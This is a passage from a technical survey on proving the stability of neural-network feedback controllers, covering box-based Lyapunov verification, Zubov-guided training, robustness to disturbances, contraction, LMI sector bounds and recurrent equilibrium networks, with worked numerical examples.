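Verifiers work on boxes, and a trajectory can leave a box while V is still falling. Take the loop

x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂, with V = x₁² + 100x₂²,

and suppose that the verifier has checked only the box where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. V falls at every step inside it. From (0, 1), however, the state jumps to (2, 0.5). V has dropped from 100 to 29, but the state is now outside the box, where the real loop may obey different equations and nobody has proved anything.

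The certified set therefore has to be forward invariant, which means that no trajectory starting in it ever leaves. The older remedy was to take the largest level set that fits inside the box. In this example that is V < 1, a thin ellipse of area 0.31. Yang and colleagues use the part of a level set V < ρ that lies in the box, even if the level set itself sticks out. For every x in the box, the verifier must prove that

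V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and the next state is in the box,

where κ > 0 sets the rate of decrease. A state in the certified set then moves to a state that is in the box and has a smaller V, so it is still in the set. The example satisfies this condition up to ρ = 7.25, which gives an area of 1.05, more than three times the ellipse. The condition also asks nothing of states with V ≥ ρ, where a decrease would be of no use.

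In continuous time the state cannot jump, so the second requirement becomes that the velocity must point inwards wherever the level set meets a face of the box.

### Proving an inequality over a whole box

α,β-CROWN proves such inequalities with two techniques, linear bound propagation and branch-and-bound. Policy A from the previous section is small enough to follow by hand. Its plant is x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k), and for positive x the policy is the ReLU network u = −1.5x + max(0, 1.5x − 1). With V = x², the verifier has to prove that

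F(x) = x² − (next state)²

is positive for every x between 0.4 and 1.6.

Plain interval arithmetic replaces each quantity with its range. The input u lies between −2.4 and 0.8, so the next state lies between −1.8 and 3.2, and F is at least 0.16 − 10.24 = −10.08. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because interval arithmetic treats the terms 1.5x and −1.5x as independent when they actually cancel.

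Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on x, by enclosing it between two straight lines:

- The 1.5x terms cancel, which leaves next state = max(0, z) with z = 1.5x − 1.
- Since z runs from −0.4 to 1.4, max(0, z) lies below the line joining its endpoints, which is 1.167x − 0.467. It also lies above 0, so the next state is between 0 and 1.4.
- On that range the square of the next state is at most 1.4 times the next state.
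- The other square, x², lies above its tangent at x = 1, which is 2x − 1.

Together these give F ≥ 0.367x − 0.347, whose lowest value on the range is −0.20. This bound is much tighter than −10.08 but still not positive. Branch-and-bound cuts the range in two and repeats the calculation on each half, where straight lines fit the curves more closely.

| Method | Range of x | Proved lower bound on F |
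|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.4 to 1.6 | −10.08 |
| Linear bounds | 0.4 to 1.6 | −0.20 |
| Linear bounds | 0.4 to 1 | 0.07 |
| Linear bounds | 1 to 1.6 | 0.51 |

Both halves now have positive bounds, so V decreases at every state between 0.4 and 1.6. The true minimum of F is 0.16.

α,β-CROWN bounds the output of a real network by working backwards from the output to the state, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The line that bounds a ReLU unit from below can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the program can tune these slopes to tighten the bound on the output. When verification fails on a box, a common rule is to split the side where slope times width is largest. The number of boxes is the main obstacle to scaling. Cutting every side into four gives 16 boxes for a plant with two states and about 17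 million for one with twelve.

The older tool for this job is dReal, a satisfiability solver. It searches for a state that satisfies the negation of the claim, and it proves the claim by showing that no such state exists. Like a neural network verifier, dReal cuts the region into boxes, but it bounds each one with plain intervals and runs only on CPUs. If it still can't decide a box that has become narrower than a set tolerance, it reports a possible violation. dReal accepts a wide range of functions, including sines and tanh units, whereas the solver Z3 can handle unbounded regions but only for polynomials.

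Continuous-time plants are harder to verify because the decrease condition ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 multiplies the derivatives of one network by the output of another, and linear bounds on products are loose. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended α,β-CROWN to this case with bounds designed for the bell-shaped derivatives of tanh and sigmoid units. Earlier programs searched for the largest provable level set by bisection and ran a full verification for each guess. Theirs shrinks the level set whenever it finds a counterexample and continues without rechecking the boxes it has already proved, since those proofs remain valid for the smaller set.

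### The hole around the equilibrium

The Lyapunov function V and its rate of change are both zero at the equilibrium. Any bound on a box containing that point therefore includes zero, so splitting the box into smaller ones can never prove a strict inequality there. For this reason, verification usually leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

Li and colleagues leave the level set V ≤ c₁ out of the proof and show that V decreases between c₁ and a larger value c₂. Given the inward condition on the faces of the box, both level sets are forward invariant, and every trajectory that starts in the larger one reaches the smaller one in finite time. It then stays there, but it need not converge to the target and could circle it forever. In the systems they verified fully, the excluded set takes up at most 0.08% of the region's volume, and 0.003% for the cart-pole. In higher dimensions,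 however, a set with a small share of the volume can still be fairly wide. A copy of the cart-pole's four-dimensional region, shrunk to 0.003% of its volume, would still be 7% as wide.

Proving stability near the origin takes a separate argument based on the linearised model. Hu and colleagues exclude a ball around the origin from the verifier's check and use the indirect method's quadratic function xᵀPx there. They use a bound on the closed loop's second derivatives to show how far from the origin this function decreases. The two proofs can be combined if a level set of xᵀPx contains the whole excluded ball and lies where xᵀPx provably decreases. For a controlled version of the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos, the excluded ball had radius 0.1, and the largest radius the proof could cover was 0.83. The margin was smaller for a magnetically levitated iron ball, where the excluded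 radius was 0.04 and the largest possible was 0.062.

This connection is not fully proved. Hu and colleagues bound the second derivative by the largest value found at sampled points, which may be smaller than the true maximum. They also sample only inside the excluded ball, although the argument applies the bound in a larger one. The gap looks repairable, since a verifier that can bound derivatives could supply a rigorous bound over the larger ball.

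A hole can also hide a real error. Li and colleagues examined two earlier continuous-time methods and found controllers for which the target was not an equilibrium. The code of *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a 2019 method by Chang, Roohi and Gao, used a network without bias terms for a vehicle following a curved path. Such a network outputs zero at the target, but the vehicle must keep steering to stay on the curve. The networks that Wang and Fazlyab released with a 2024 method had a similar fault. For the double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, the correct input at the target is zero, but the controller applied 0.3733, more than a third of the permitted maximum.

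If the network's output at the target, φ(x*), is not zero, a mass at rest there accelerates away. If V is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at the target, V then increases along the motion just beside the target, on the side the mass drifts towards, so the decrease condition is false there. A check that skips a neighbourhood of the target can miss this. Subtracting φ(x*) inside the controller, as Yang and colleagues do, removes the error without any drawback.

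### Zubov's theorem and larger regions

An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies some part of the region of attraction. In the middle of the last century the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found a stricter set of conditions that picks out the whole of it. Suppose that on a set A a function W satisfies W(0) = 0 and 0 < W(x) < 1 elsewhere, tends to 1 at the edge of A, and obeys

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)·(1 − W(x))

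for some positive definite Ψ. Then A is exactly the region of attraction. One solution is

W(x) = tanh(a·∫‖x(t)‖^p dt),

where the integral runs along the trajectory from x for all future time. If the trajectory fails to converge, the integral is infinite and W is 1.

For the earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³, with a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½·ln(1 − x²) and the formula reduces to W(x) = x²/(2 − x²). W reaches 1 at x = ±1, the true edge of the region of attraction.

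Li and colleagues train V to behave like W. Computing the integral for every training state would mean simulating each trajectory until it settles, so they simulate for a short time T and let the network's own value at the end stand for the rest:

W(x) = tanh(a·∫₀ᵀ‖x(t)‖^p dt + artanh W(x(T))).

A T as short as a hundredth of a second already helped.

The program also uses the fact that the region ends where W reaches 1 to choose where to sample. In each round, gradient steps move one batch of states into the current estimate of the region and another batch to where V is close to 1. Training only on samples outside the region would tend to shrink it to nothing, and training only on samples inside would not make it grow. In higher dimensions, random sampling gives almost only outside points. For example, the final region for the cart-pole fills less than 1% of its training box.

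The box starts small and grows during training. From time to time, the program simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and enlarges the box to include the farthest points that the convergent trajectories reach. For the double integrator, the position range grew from ±1 to ±27.6. With a fixed box, the user would have had to guess that range in advance. A round of counterexample-guided training follows this stage.

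Li and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and tested it on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. When they replaced guided sampling with random sampling, no run produced a controller that passed even a test on simulated trajectories. Counterexample training alone also failed that test in every run. With the first stage alone, every run passed the trajectory test, but an adversarial search found violations in all of them. With the full method, every run passed the trajectory test and the adversarial search found no violations.

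### Which regions are proved

The method was tested on nine systems, two of them under both a generous and a tight input limit, with five runs of each. The third column below compares the average volume of the region with that from the best of three earlier methods.

| System | States | Volume against best baseline | Evidence | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2.9 times | Proof | 3.94 s | 39,265 s |
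| Double integrator | 2 | 2.3 times | Proof | 3.00 s | 359 s |
| Pendulum, generous limit | 2 | 6.0 times | Proof | 3.64 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, tight limit | 2 | 3.8 times | Proof | 3.94 s | 1,709 s |
| Path tracking, generous limit | 2 | 5.1 times | Proof | 3.77 s | 114 s |
| Path tracking, tight limit | 2 | 5.0 times | Proof | 3.67 s | 142 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 330 times | Proof | 76,443 s | No answer |
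| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | 383 times | Adversarial search | – | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 149,000 times | Adversarial search; invariance of an inner set proved | 209,504 s (inner set) | – |
| Ducted fan | 6 | No baseline | Adversarial search | – | – |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | No baseline | Sampled trajectories | – | – |

Li and colleagues report a 5- to 150,000-fold gain in volume, but their own figures give only a 2.3-fold gain over the best baseline for the double integrator. The largest gains are for the six-state systems, where nobody has proved that the new region is valid. Volume ratios also make these gains look bigger than they are, since a six-dimensional region with 149,000 times the volume is about seven times as wide in each direction, which is still a large improvement. The baselines are also discrete-time methods, whose decrease condition contains no derivatives of the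 Lyapunov function V and is easier to verify.

Verification time grows quickly with the number of states. Verification took four seconds for a system with two states and 21 hours for one with four, ten times as long as training the cart-pole controller. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN needed 58 hours to check a very thin band around the level set V = 0.2. That check proves that trajectories starting inside the level set never leave it, but not that they converge.

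### What a million successful trajectories prove

Li and colleagues simulated the full quadrotor from over a million starting states sampled from the claimed region, and every trajectory converged. Longer adversarial searches often found states where V increases, even after prolonged counterexample training. The trained V is therefore not a valid Lyapunov function on the claimed region, and the evidence for convergence comes from the simulated trajectories.

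If a fraction p of the region fails to converge, the chance that n independent samples all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million samples, this chance is below 5% when p exceeds 3 in a million. A million successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, that at most 3 in a million points in the region fail, provided the samples are independent and were not used in training. Few engineering tests establish a failure rate this low.

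However, the bound is on volume, and in twelve dimensions a region with a small volume can still be wide. A failing region with the same shape as the claimed one and 35% of its width would fill only 3 millionths of it, and there would be a 5% chance that all the samples missed it. If gusts tend to push the drone into that part of the state space, it may fail far more often than 3 times in a million. Random sampling also never finds a failing set of zero volume, such as an isolated second equilibrium. For the model in question, a proof of the decrease condition would rule out all of these cases outside the hole.

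### Disturbances

So far the plant has followed its equations exactly. Let the scalar example become dx/dt = −x + x³ + d, where d is any signal that stays between −0.2 and 0.2. With V = x²/2,

dV/dt ≤ −x² + x⁴ + 0.2·|x|,

which is negative for |x| between 0.21 and 0.88. Every trajectory that starts within 0.88 ends up within about 0.21 of the target and stays there. Convergence to zero is too much to ask, since a constant d of 0.2 holds the state at 0.21.

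Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train and verify networks for this kind of guarantee. Their plant is dx/dt = f(x, u) + G·d, where the disturbance d may depend on time and state but never exceeds a known size ε(x). The worst disturbance pushes V uphill as hard as it can, so the condition to prove is

∇V·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V·G‖·ε(x) < 0

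at every x outside a small ball around the target. The state then ends up within a fixed distance of the target, and that distance depends on the size of the ball.

The extra term makes verification harder, so Wei and colleagues use only Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They derive explicit limits on the second and third derivatives of these networks, which give tighter bounds on each box than intervals do. The restriction barely limits the choice of V, because a Lyapunov function multiplied by a small positive constant is still a Lyapunov function, but it makes the controller somewhat less flexible. They tested the method on six simulated systems, up to a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

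The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a discrete-time version that is simpler to state. If V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + v, where v is the most that a disturbance can add to V, then the level set V ≤ ρ is invariant as long as ρ is at least v/κ and the state stays in the box. Faster decrease therefore lets the loop tolerate larger disturbances.

### Targets that move

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one state, but a drone usually has to follow a path. Contraction is the matching property. A loop is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks exponentially, where a matrix M(x) that varies with the state defines the distance. The certificate is now M. With J the matrix of derivatives of the closed loop and c the rate of shrinkage, it must satisfy

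MJ + JᵀM + dM/dt + 2cM ⪯ 0,

meaning that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained and certified a controller and M for a ten-state quadrotor in 644 seconds. They put the verifier's bounds into the training loss, so a loss of zero is itself a proof. Much of the gain comes from writing M as ΘᵀΘ and factoring Θᵀ out of the condition, which gives an equivalent condition in which each variable appears fewer times. In their one-dimensional example, the original formula gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is inconclusive, while the factored one gives −5 to 0, which is a proof. They also use a theorem that reduces the number of corner cases to check for an interval matrix from 2¹⁰⁰ to 1,024.

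Ten states in eleven minutes and four states in 21 hours are not directly comparable, because the claims differ. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that their region is forward invariant, and they place no limits on the inputs. In their simulations, some trajectories left the certified region, although the controller brought them back. The tracking guarantee holds only if a tube around the planned path stays inside the region. Under their simplest estimate of the tube's size, the starting error can be at most about a seventh of the distance to the region's nearest edge. That edge is a tilt of π/8, or 0.39 radians, so the estimate covers a starting position error of about 5.5 centimetres in a region 20 metres wide. A sharper calculation may well allow a larger error.

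### Plants known only from data

Hu and colleagues assume that the plant has the form dx/dt = A·Z(x, u), with Z a known list of functions, such as products of states, and A an unknown matrix of coefficients. Clean and sufficiently varied measurements determine A exactly. Noisy ones leave a whole set of possible plants, and V has to decrease for all of them. Let X₁ hold the measured velocities, let q be the weights with which the recorded samples reproduce Z at the current state, and let Δ be a matrix that bounds the noise. The condition is

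2·∇V·X₁q + α·‖∇V·Δ‖² + ‖q‖²/α < 0.

The first term is twice the decrease estimated from the data. The other two together bound any error that the noise could have caused, by the inequality 2ab ≤ αa² + b²/α, where α is a positive number learned along with the weights. The guarantee fails if the list Z omits a term that the real plant has.

In *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Coulson and Xu analyze an already trained network controller on a linear plant with unknown matrices, as when someone moves a policy from a simulator to hardware. Without identifying a model, they check a matrix inequality built from one recorded trajectory, which also yields a region of attraction. If there is no noise, three recorded steps are enough for a plant with two states and one input, but the steps must vary enough to separate the effect of the input from that of the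 states. This is impossible if the controller acted linearly during recording, because the input is then a fixed combination of the states. If the noise has limited energy, the inequality covers every linear plant that could have produced the recorded data.

### The model and the machine

Every proof in this section is about a mathematical model, which can differ from the real system. A real quadrotor's frame bends and its battery voltage drops. Its processor holds each input constant for a few milliseconds, whereas a continuous-time proof assumes that the input responds to the state instantly. Most of the proofs also assume that the state is known exactly. An engineer could reasonably object that a good flight test is more useful than a proof about an inaccurate model.

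The robust versions address part of this. A certificate with a disturbance bound holds for any machine whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that bound, whatever the cause. The data-based conditions do the same for unknown coefficients. Yang and colleagues deal with incomplete measurement by training a third network to estimate the state, and they prove jointly that the state and the estimation error converge. Their pendulum controller receives only the angle, and its motor can supply just a third of the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. Including the estimation error doubles the number of dimensions in the verification problem.

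Each of these guarantees still depends on an unproved assumption about the size of the disturbance, the noise level, the list of functions or the linearity of the plant. These assumptions are easier to test than stability itself, because an engineer doesn't have to wait to see where whole trajectories end. The engineer can record what the machine does in each short interval, subtract what the model predicts, and compare the difference with the bound ε(x). A single difference above the bound refutes the assumption, but a long record with none above it is only statistical evidence for the assumption, as the million trajectories were for the quadrotor.

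Choosing a very generous bound to be safe can make certification impossible. In the scalar example, raising the bound on d from 0.2 towards 0.385 widens the zone in which the state may end up and shrinks the set of safe starting states until the two meet. Beyond 0.385, this controller has no region left to certify.

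## Guarantees drawn from the structure of the network

Box-by-box verification slows down sharply as the number of states grows. Two other approaches avoid boxes altogether. One replaces every neuron with an inequality, which turns the stability proof into a single matrix problem. The other gives the controller a form that is stable for every setting of the weights, so stability doesn't need to be checked after training. Both require stronger assumptions about the plant than a verifier does.

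### Replacing a neuron with an inequality

The output η of a ReLU unit always lies between 0 and its input z. So do the outputs of a tanh unit and of a motor that saturates at 1. For all of them

η·(z − η) ≥ 0.

Control engineers say that such a function lies in the sector [0, 1] because its graph stays between the lines η = 0 and η = z. A leaky ReLU that halves negative inputs lies in the narrower sector [0.5, 1].

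Take the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.4φ(x(k)), where φ may be any function in the sector [0, 1]. Let V = x² and η = φ(x). Then

(0.5x + 0.4η)² − 0.81x² + 0.72·η(x − η) = −0.56(x − η)².

Since the right-hand side is never positive and the last term on the left is never negative, V(next state) ≤ 0.81·V(x). The state therefore shrinks to at most 0.9 of its size at every step, from any starting state. No better rate holds for the whole sector, because φ(x) = x makes the next state exactly 0.9x.

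In this small case, the next state lies between 0.5x and 0.9x, so the answer is clear without algebra. The algebra also extends to systems with many states and neurons, where a solver looks for a separate number for each neuron in place of 0.72.

### The theorems for stability and cost

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, carry this out for a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with measurements y = Cx. Their controller is

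η = φ(Wη + Uy), u = Ky + Nη,

where η lists the outputs of all the neurons. In an ordinary layered network, W only passes outputs forward from one layer to the next, so a program can compute the layers in order. A general W may contain loops, and the equation for η might then have no solution or several. For the usual activation functions it has exactly one if the largest eigenvalue of |W|, the matrix of absolute values, is below 1.

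Write z = Wη + Uy for the neurons' inputs and V(x) = xᵀPx. The stability theorem asks for a positive definite P, a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron and a rate ρ < 1 such that

V(next state) − ρ²·V(x) + 2·Σ λᵢηᵢ(zᵢ − ηᵢ) ≤ 0

for all x and η, including combinations that the network never produces. If they exist, then V(x(k)) ≤ ρ^(2k)·V(x(0)) from every starting state. The proof is short. On a real trajectory every term of the sum is non-negative, so dropping the sum leaves V(next state) ≤ ρ²·V(x).

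The check is easy because x and η are allowed to vary independently. The left side then becomes a quadratic form, and the condition requires only that one symmetric matrix have no positive eigenvalue. For a fixed controller and a fixed ρ, this matrix is linear in P and the multipliers, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which standard convex solvers can handle. The matrix has one row per state and one per neuron, so its size grows only linearly with the number of states, unlike the number of boxes in a verifier.

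The cost theorem has the same shape. With a discount factor γ and cost weights Q and R, it requires

γ·V(next state) − V(x) + xᵀQx + uᵀRu + 2·Σ λᵢηᵢ(zᵢ − ηᵢ) ≤ 0.

The total discounted cost from x(0) is then at most V(x(0)). This follows from dropping the sum again, multiplying the inequality at step k by γ^k and adding over all steps. The V terms cancel in pairs, apart from V(x(0)) and a last term that can only lower the bound.

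A cost certificate does not by itself prove stability. The loop x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) diverges, but it passes the cost test with γ = 0.8, stage cost x² and P = 8.5. As in the earlier discussion of discounting, V is guaranteed to decrease only where the stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)·V.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui apply the cost theorem to the unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with stage cost x² + 0.05u² and γ = 0.98. The controller has two leaky ReLU units that feed into each other. With the LMI, they prove that the cost is at most 1.3006·x(0)², which is 21% above the true cost of 1.0744·x(0)². The stage cost in this example is large enough that V also falls. They can compute the true cost because the bends in the two units cancel exactly, leaving the linear controller u = −1.217x, but the certificate cannot use this cancellation.

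Both theorems assume a controller without biases. If the controller has biases, the same LMIs apply to deviations from the equilibrium, provided that the sector's bounds hold for the slope of φ and not just for its graph.

### What the inequalities leave out

Cancellation can do worse than loosen a bound. Consider

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.6φ(x(k)) − 0.6φ(x(k)).

The two neurons are identical and their outputs cancel, so the state halves at every step. The LMI, however, treats the outputs η₁ and η₂ as independent, each anywhere between 0 and x. With η₁ = x and η₂ = 0 the next state is 1.1x, so no choice of P and multipliers can satisfy the LMI.

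An extra inequality repairs this example. If two neurons share an activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, then

(η₁ − η₂)·[(z₁ − z₂) − (η₁ − η₂)] ≥ 0.

Here z₁ and z₂ both equal x, so the inequality reduces to −(η₁ − η₂)² ≥ 0, which forces η₁ = η₂. Covering every pair of neurons makes the problem larger, since a network with 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs.

The test can fail for a different reason when the plant is unstable. The sector [0, 1] includes φ = 0, so the test must also cover a network whose neurons are all off, which leaves only the linear term Ky to stabilise the plant. In the example with the coefficient 1.2, K is zero, and the certificate works because a leaky ReLU always passes on at least half of its input. If the units are replaced with ordinary ReLUs that don't feed into each other, the controller is exactly u = −0.7x and the state halves at every step, but the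 test fails because it must allow for both units being off at once. Calafiore and El Ghaoui warn that their method is conservative for ReLU and saturating units on unstable plants.

The remedy is to seek a local guarantee instead of a global one. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use sector bounds that hold only near the equilibrium and are narrower than the global ones. Policy A from the section on linearised models shows how this helps. Its plant is x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k) and its controller is u = −sat(1.5x). No global test can certify this system, because states with |x| > 2 diverge. For |x| ≤ 1.9, however, the motor's push is between |x|/1.9 and 1.5|x| in magnitude. The magnitude of the next state is therefore at most 0.974|x|, so every state in this range stays in it and converges to zero. The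 same argument works for any limit below 2 in place of 1.9.

### Earlier certificates, and training towards one

Control engineers applied sector bounds to loops with one imperfectly known component long before the method was used on neural networks. In 1997 Megretski and Rantzer published a general theory of integral quadratic constraints, in which the inequality has to hold only for the total over time, not at each instant, so the unknown component can have memory.

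In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) applied this theory to reinforcement learning. They bound how fast each output of the policy may change with each measurement. If a matrix problem has a solution for those bounds, the energy of the plant's response is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of the disturbances. The result holds while the policy is still learning, as long as every update keeps it within the bounds, but it assumes that the linear part of the plant is stable without control. They tested the method on aircraft flying in formation and on frequency control in a power grid.

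Later work differs mainly in how finely it describes the network. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) treats the network as a single block and writes the decrease of V as one quadratic inequality in the state and the network's output. Yin and colleagues work neuron by neuron and add a separate constraint for uncertainty in the plant. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) designs controllers for loops that contain a network and multiply states by inputs.

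All of this tests a finished controller. Choosing the weights together with P and the multipliers is no longer a convex problem, because the unknowns multiply each other. Calafiore and El Ghaoui, who also prove that a saturating network can beat every linear controller on one plant with a limited motor, propose a loop of training and testing:

1. Train the controller in simulation.
2. After each update, shrink W if necessary so that the absolute values in each of its rows add up to less than 1, which keeps the solution for η unique.
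3. Solve the LMI for the trained controller.
4. If the LMI has no solution, retrain with a penalty on the violation or change the architecture.

They describe this as a heuristic, and nothing guarantees that it ever produces a controller that passes.

### Feeding the network only the prediction error

Training can avoid this risk if every candidate controller is stable. Suppose that the plant is already stable, either by itself or with a conventional base controller inside it, and that a disturbance w acts on it:

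x(k) = f(x(k−1), u(k−1)) + w(k), with w(0) = x(0).

Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, compute the additional input in two steps:

ŵ(k) = x(k) − f(x(k−1), u(k−1))

u(k) = M(ŵ(0), …, ŵ(k)).

The first step reconstructs the disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state. M is the learned part and may have memory. Engineers call this arrangement internal model control.

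If the model is exact, ŵ equals w because the effect of all past inputs cancels in the subtraction. The input is therefore M(w), and the controller's actions do not feed back to it through the measurements. As with Furieri's locally stabilising controllers, the loop is equivalent to a chain of stable systems, which is stable. "Stable" here means that an incoming signal with a finite sum of squares produces an outgoing signal with a finite sum of squares, so the state goes to zero if the disturbances die out quickly enough.

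A small example shows how much freedom this gives. Let the plant be x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k), and let M multiply its input by a constant g, so that u = g·ŵ. If x(0) = 1 and no disturbance follows, ŵ is 1 at step 0 and 0 afterwards. With g = 3, the state goes from 1 to 3.5 and then halves at every step, converging to zero. Ordinary feedback with the same constant, u = 3x, would multiply the state by 3.5 at every step.

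Furieri and colleagues also prove the converse, that with an exact model, every controller that keeps such a plant stable has this form for some stable M. For any stabilising controller, M can be the map from disturbances to inputs that the controller produces in the closed loop. The controller built from this M gives the same first input as the original, which leads to the same next state, then the same second input, and so on. If the plant needed a base controller that is not itself a stable system, the construction still guarantees stability but may exclude some stabilising controllers.

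This notion of stability is weaker than Lyapunov's in one respect. If M outputs 100·0.9^k regardless of ŵ, its output has a finite sum of squares and so satisfies the theorem's condition, but it drives a plant that starts at rest at its target far away before the plant returns. Requiring a finite gain, ‖u‖ ≤ g_M·‖ŵ‖, rules this out, because zero disturbance then produces zero input.

The assumption that the plant is already stable is also stronger than it may seem, since it has to hold for every added input that dies out. It can fail when the motor has limited force. Policy A brings its plant to rest from x = 1.5 by pushing with full force. If an added input of 0.5 halves that push for two steps, the state goes to 1.75 and then to 2.125, and no controller can bring it back from there.

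### Recurrent equilibrium networks

M has to come from a family of stable systems that gradient descent can search. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) provides one. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has an internal state ξ, which is its memory, and a list η of neuron outputs. At each step it solves an equation of the form η = φ(linear function of ξ, η and the input), then computes the next ξ and the output as linear functions of the same three quantities. This is the implicit network of Calafiore and El Ghaoui with memory added.

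Every REN in the family is contracting, so two copies that start with different memories but receive the same inputs converge to each other. As before, the proof replaces neurons with sector inequalities and ends in an LMI, but the inequalities now apply to the difference between the two copies. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the same LMI guarantees that the equation for η has exactly one solution.

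Solving an LMI at every training step would limit the method to small networks. Revay and colleagues avoid this by working backwards: they start with a matrix that satisfies the LMI and read the weights from it. For any matrix X at all, H = XᵀX + εI is positive definite when ε > 0. Take the simplest case, one internal state and no neurons, with the update ξ(k+1) = (F/E)·ξ(k). The LMI says that the matrix with rows (2E − P, F) and (F, P) is positive definite. Setting this matrix equal to H gives P = h₂₂, F = h₁₂ and E = (h₁₁ + h₂₂)/2, so that

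F/E = 2h₁₂/(h₁₁ + h₂₂).

Because H is positive definite, |h₁₂| is less than √(h₁₁h₂₂), which is at most (h₁₁ + h₂₂)/2. So |F/E| < 1 for every X, and gradient descent can change the entries of X freely without leaving the stable range.

The family of recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) contains all stable linear systems, all deep feedforward networks, and several earlier families of stable recurrent networks. Revay and colleagues used an ordinary gradient method to train RENs with about 118,000 parameters on vibration data from an F-16 fighter. Every REN has a finite gain from changes in its input to changes in its output, and a designer can set an upper limit on that gain in advance. A REN that has no biases and whose memory starts at zero also produces zero output when its input is zero.

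The family does not contain every contracting network, because the LMI is sufficient but not necessary. The extra inequality for pairs of identical neurons does not help, because contraction compares two arbitrary trajectories, and identical neurons can respond differently to the same change of input if they start from different inputs. The family therefore excludes weights like those of the cancelling pair, although in that case a simpler member behaves identically.

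### Stopping early, constraints and optimality

Every X gives a stable M, so the loop is stable throughout training, including before the first step and at a poor local minimum. An engineer can therefore stop training at any time and still have a stable controller. Methods that test the controller afterwards cannot guarantee this.

The theorem guarantees only stability. In the example with u = g·ŵ, the best constant for bringing the state to zero is g = −0.5, which does so in one step. The constant g = 3 is also admissible, but it at first more than triples the state. If the plant had to stay within |x| ≤ 2, g = 3 would break that limit while still satisfying the theorem.

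Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, try to train controllers of this kind to respect limits on states and inputs. Their algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the controller and a projection of the simulated trajectories onto the permitted set. If the simulated trajectories come to match their projections, the limits hold on the sampled training trajectories, but they have no proof that this happens. In their simulations, controllers trained this way violated the limits less than those trained with penalty terms in the loss, but also controlled the plant more cautiously.

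Input limits are easier to enforce than state limits, because a projection can impose them directly, whereas enforcing state limits requires predicting what the plant will do. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) adds a projection that keeps the learned input within its permitted set.

The trained controller is not guaranteed to be optimal, because the training cost is usually not convex and gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. A REN of fixed size may also be unable to represent the best M. Finally, training minimises the average cost over sampled disturbances and a finite number of steps, so any conclusion about the cost under new disturbances requires a statistical argument, such as a PAC-Bayes bound.

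### When the model is wrong

If the real plant differs from the model by some Δ(x, u), then ŵ = w + Δ(x, u). The reconstructed disturbance now depends on the controller's own past inputs, so the loop closes again and can become unstable. Furieri and colleagues show that it stays stable if

g_M < 1/[g_Δ·(g_F + 1)],

where g_M is the gain of M, g_Δ the gain of the model error and g_F the gain of the real plant from its inputs and disturbances to its state. The condition follows one signal round the loop. M multiplies its size by at most g_M, the plant's response contributes the factor g_F + 1, and the model error contributes g_Δ. If the product is below 1, the signal shrinks on every round.

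Suppose the plant in the example is really x(k+1) = 0.6x(k) + u(k), but the controller's model still uses the coefficient 0.5. Then g_Δ = 0.1 and g_F = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, and the condition guarantees stability for |g| below 2.86. The loop is in fact stable for positive g up to 4. It diverges at g = 5, although with an exact model it would be stable for any g.

As the model error goes to zero, the upper bound on g_M goes to infinity and the full freedom returns. Furieri and colleagues leave open how much model error worsens the best achievable cost. The answer is known only for linear plants with quadratic costs.

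### A power grid whose generators come and go

A DC microgrid links small generating units and their loads through direct-current lines. In *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) simulate one with up to six units. The units' conventional voltage controllers keep the grid stable when units join or leave. Saccani and colleagues add a small REN to each unit, which has six internal states and six neurons and exchanges signals with its neighbours.

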